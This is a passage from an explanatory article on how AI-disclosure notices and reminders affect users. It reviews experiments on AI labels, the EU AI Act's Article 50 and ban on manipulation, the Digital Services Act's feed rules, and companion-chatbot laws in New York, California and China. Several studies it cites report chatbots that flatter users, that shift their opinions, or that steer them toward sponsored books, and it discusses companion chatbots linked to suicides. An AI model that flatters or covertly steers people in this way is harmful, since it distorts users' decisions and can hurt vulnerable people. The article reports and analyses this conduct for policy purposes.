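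A study by Marvel and Ju, which Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues cite, offers some support for this explanation. Warnings didn't stop a flattering AI from making people overconfident in political discussions, so a political subject isn't enough to make warnings work. The writing assistant fits the explanation less well, because it favored a fixed side on each issue. Many writers could have kept their original opinion by resisting it, yet the warnings failed. To test the explanation, researchers could give the same warning to people whose chatbot argues for their existing view and to people whose chatbot argues against it.

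A notice might also work better if it suggested an action, such as asking the chatbot to describe the quarrel as the user's sister would. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues would prefer to change the chatbot so that it offers several perspectives or asks questions before it takes a side. The user would then have something to compare its first answer with, instead of having to guess how much to discount it.

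### Feeling less heard

AI labels can also make a reply less comforting. Yin and colleagues (2024) studied how heard people felt after a response from an AI or a human. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the AI's responses generally made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard when they believed that an AI had replied. Accurate labels removed the AI's advantage, so that its responses and the humans' did equally well.

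*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a later study that found the same effect using only AI-written responses with randomly assigned labels. People rated the responses labeled as human more empathetic. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labeled as AI 0.27 standard deviations lower for empathy and 0.28 lower for reliability than advice labeled as human. They rated advice labeled as the work of a human with AI no higher than advice labeled as AI.

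All these studies compare an AI label with a human one, so they probably overstate the negative effect of a label on people who already know they are using a chatbot. In the experiment on quarrels, the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" didn't make people feel any less understood. The negative effect is likely to be greatest for people who thought a human had answered, and they also have the most to learn from the label.

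## Laws that require disclosure and repeated reminders

Lawmakers have mostly required companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, the kind of notice that had the least effect in these experiments. Some now require companies to repeat the notice.

### The European Union's notice

The broadest rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, most of which has applied since August 2, 2026. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the current wording. Companies that provide an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it so that users learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction. The rule doesn't apply if this would already be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". It also doesn't apply to systems that the law authorizes for detecting or investigating crimes, unless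 the public uses them to report crimes.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these obligations. They aren't binding, but regulators will probably rely on them. One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not, nor is calling the software an "assistant". A chatbot must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions, health or financial advice, and conversations with children or people in distress. It also wants companies to avoid "banner blindness", in which people stop seeing a notice because they are used to it.

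The stated purpose is to prevent overreliance and help people calibrate their trust. That may be too much to expect from such a notice, since the AI label had no detectable effect on trust in the experiment on quarrels.

The rule also leaves out much of the AI that people stop noticing. The Commission lists recommender systems and text autocompletion among the systems that don't interact directly with people. This article therefore doesn't require Instagram to tell the woman who quarreled with her sister that software ranks her videos, and the writing assistant that shifted people's views on the death penalty would probably need no notice either. The assistant's provider might have to mark the generated text in a machine-readable format, but writers can't see that mark.

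Other parts of Article 50 cover what people publish. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A private person who posts a deepfake for fun has no such duty, and a platform that only hosts the video isn't responsible under the Act for labeling it, so the woman could still come across unlabeled deepfakes in her feed.

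Amendments to the Act came into force in July 2026, but they barely changed these dates. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period was for machine-readable marking by systems on the market before August 2, and it ended on December 2. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

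### When the AI is obvious

The Commission says the exception for obvious AI should apply only where an average user would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognize one when they use it. The exception doesn't normally cover a chatbot open to the general public, including children. The Commission's examples of obvious AI include coding tools sold only to professional developers, characters in a single-player video game, and systems that help trained health professionals with diagnosis.

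A doctor using such a diagnostic system knows that it is an AI, but by her fortieth patient of the day, she may read its suggestion without thinking about where it came from. The exception depends on whether she would recognize the AI, so it still applies when she knows about the AI but has stopped noticing it. The word "observant" doesn't fix this, because it describes how carefully someone looks at the system, and a careful person can recognize an AI and later stop thinking about it.

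A notice might not help the doctor either. But if regulators want people to keep an AI in mind, they should not exempt it just because it is obvious, since people probably stop noticing the most familiar tools first.

Elsewhere in its guidelines, the Commission describes the aim of the rule as "ongoing awareness" throughout the interaction, and says reminders are for continued awareness. The Slovenian regulator, AKOS, is more explicit. In *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, it recommends repeating the notice during use, particularly for vulnerable people, because they are more likely to lose awareness of the AI in a long session. But a company that qualifies for the exception doesn't have to give its users a notice under this rule, so it doesn't have to remind them either.

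### Explaining the feed

A different European law, the Digital Services Act, covers feeds. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems, including which criteria matter most and why, and any options users have for changing them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union must also offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

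The first duty comes close to requiring platforms to tell users what a feed favors. A user could learn, for instance, that the feed ranks videos higher when people like her watch them to the end. But the Act requires platforms to put this explanation in their terms and conditions. The Commission won't accept a chatbot's notice there, because users often don't read the terms. Those who do will learn how the feed works, but probably not while they are scrolling.

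The feed without profiling is more useful because it gives people something to compare with, as FeedVis did by showing Facebook users the posts they had missed. After an evening of videos about family breakups, the woman could switch feeds and see how many still appeared. But she would have to think of switching, and a feed that doesn't use her personal data can still favor whatever holds most people's attention. None of the laws discussed here gives chatbot users an equivalent, such as a second answer from a version trained not to flatter.

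### The ban on manipulation

The AI Act also bans some manipulation outright. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
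3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behavior and the harm.

Subliminal techniques, such as flashing an image too fast to register, are the extreme case of influence that people don't notice. The EU AI Act's ban covers these and, according to Recital 29, techniques that people are aware of but can't resist. On this point European law is closer to Klenk, who thinks manipulation can be open, than to Susser and colleagues, who define it as hidden. The ban applies even if the company doesn't intend the harm.

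The harm condition excludes many cases. In the bookshop experiment, a persuasive chatbot roughly tripled the share of people choosing a sponsored book, which is a large distortion, but an unwanted e-book is hardly a significant harm. If the woman broke with her sister for good after weeks of flattery, the harm might well be significant. Somebody would then have to show that she wouldn't have done so without the flattery, a comparison she can't make herself either.

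About a year after the ban began, the Future of Privacy Forum reported in another post in the same series that no authority had announced any enforcement action under the ban or the Act's other prohibitions.

### Every three hours

New York and California have gone further than the European Union in specifying how often a reminder must appear. Both states' laws deal with companion chatbots and also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

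New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companion chatbots to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. In *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, says the reminder must add that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The state's attorney general enforces the law.

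California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires the three-hour reminder only for users the company knows to be minors, and the reminder must also suggest a break. For adults, a company must disclose that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. This condition is much like the European exception for obvious AI and has the same weakness. People who are injured by a violation can sue the company.

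China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services in December 2025. A service would have to remind people that they are dealing with an AI when they first use it, when they log in again, and when they show signs of depending on it too much. It would also have to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. The final wording may differ.

Someone who chats for half an hour each evening would never reach a reminder that appears after three hours of conversation. The effect may also be brief for those who do reach it. If each reminder makes people notice the AI for less than two minutes, as in the earlier example with invented figures, one every three hours would raise the share of time that they have the AI in mind by about one percentage point. A suggestion to take a break doesn't depend on how long the noticing lasts, because it works if the person stops.

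This is how the rules compare on the four things that a user may fail to notice:

| Rule | Existence | Operation | Direction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, notice for chatbots | Notice at the start | Reminders in riskier settings | No | No |
| AI Act, deepfakes and public-interest text | Disclosure | Disclosure applies to the item itself | No | No |
| AI Act, manipulation ban | No | No | Bans some techniques, without telling users | Covers distorted decisions, if significant harm is likely |
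| Digital Services Act, explanation of ranking | Implied | No | Main criteria, in the terms and conditions | No |
| Digital Services Act, feed without profiling | Implied | No | A second feed to compare | No |
| New York | Notice at the start | Reminder every three hours | No | No |
| California | Notice if people would be misled | Reminder every three hours for known minors | No | No |
| China's draft | Notice | Reminders at login and on signs of dependence | No | No |

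The main disclosure in five of the eight laws is that an AI is involved. The reminders count toward operation only because they arrive while someone is using the chatbot, and their wording is still about existence. A user who reads "this is not a human" isn't told how the last answer might have been slanted. Only the Digital Services Act's rules help users see which way a system leans, and none of the eight laws requires a company to tell users how it has changed their views.

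Lawmakers have some reason to require chatbots to disclose that they are AI rather than which way their answers lean. A regulator can check in a minute whether a chatbot shows a notice, but needs an experiment to establish the lean, which may change with the next update. The notice also protects people who would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a person, though it may do little for everyone else.

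### The dispute over reminders

The laws in New York and California followed reports linking ChatGPT and Character.AI, a companion service, to several suicides. Supporters of reminders think that repeatedly telling people a chatbot isn't human makes them less dependent on it. In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (2026), an interview with the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius, Katherine Kokal notes that an American Psychological Association panel has also encouraged developers to include such reminders.

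The deaths are a strong reason to do something about companion chatbots, but they are weak evidence for reminders in particular, because they don't show that the users had forgotten they were talking to an AI or that remembering would have made them safer.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued against mandatory reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee summarizes in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They say people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to an AI and become attached anyway. Their evidence includes a study of people who described using the companion chatbot Replika. These users formed long friendships and romances with it while fully aware that it was an AI.

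Some researchers think reminders could do harm. People confide in chatbots partly because they don't fear judgment or gossip, and confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder might deepen the attachment it was supposed to prevent. Some users take comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't human, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". A reminder could make users who feel they have nobody else lonelier. The researchers' greatest fear is that a vulnerable person might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in their last message.

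The two parts of this argument are in tension. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder could upset them or make them confide more only by bringing to mind something they had stopped thinking about. That is quite possible, but then the Replika study shows only that people can become attached to a chatbot they know is an AI. They might be less attached if they thought about that more often, so the study doesn't show that reminders are useless. Legislators and their critics may both be right that reminders change what people think about, and disagree only about whether the change is good for them.

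The evidence of harm is also thin. The fear that users will try to join the chatbot rests on a few tragic cases, and Campos-Castillo acknowledges that other stresses may explain both the chatbot use and the interest in other realities. Laestadius says that Replika users found it most distressing when their companion behaved erratically, and that some described feeling suicidal. These accounts show that breaking the illusion can hurt, but erratic behavior from a companion is a much bigger shock than a line of text above the chat. In the experiment on quarrels, the AI banner didn't make people feel less understood, though they weren't chosen for being isolated and had only one conversation.

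The argument that reminders lead users to confide more is even weaker. A user who confides in a chatbot because it isn't human already has that reason before any reminder appears, so the reminder would have to make the reason more vivid. A user who had drifted into treating the chatbot as a person might just as easily become more guarded.

Laestadius told Kokal that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient", a distinction the laws mostly miss. New York's sentence about human emotion is aimed at this feeling, but the statement that the chatbot isn't human does not address it. Koplin and Moss doubt that even a notice denying consciousness would do much to change the feeling.

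Laestadius does not oppose disclosure in general. She would prohibit chatbots from lying about what they are, and companies from marketing them ambiguously. She disagrees with regulators most about timing. She and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to be riskiest when someone turns to a chatbot out of loneliness, and want research on when to pause them. The European Commission says that reminders are likely to be necessary where users may be in emotional distress or becoming attached, and China's draft rules would require them when users show signs of dependence. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, these rules would deliver reminders when they are riskiest.

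Trials that vary the timing and wording of reminders could settle much of this, and the two researchers call for them. Laestadius told Kokal that such trials are difficult because the people of most concern are in crisis. A laboratory can't easily reproduce their situation, and an ethics board may not approve the attempt. She would like the companies, which already have the data, to share it and commit to publishing the results whatever they show.

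New York requires reminders for adults and California mostly doesn't, so a company could start by comparing how long adults in each state talked to their AI companions before and after November 2025, provided it hadn't sent the same reminders to everyone. It could also randomly assign some New Yorkers to get a reminder every hour and others every three hours, since the law requires one at least every three hours. It couldn't test what Laestadius and Campos-Castillo most want to know in New York, because withholding a reminder from someone in distress for more than three hours would break the law.
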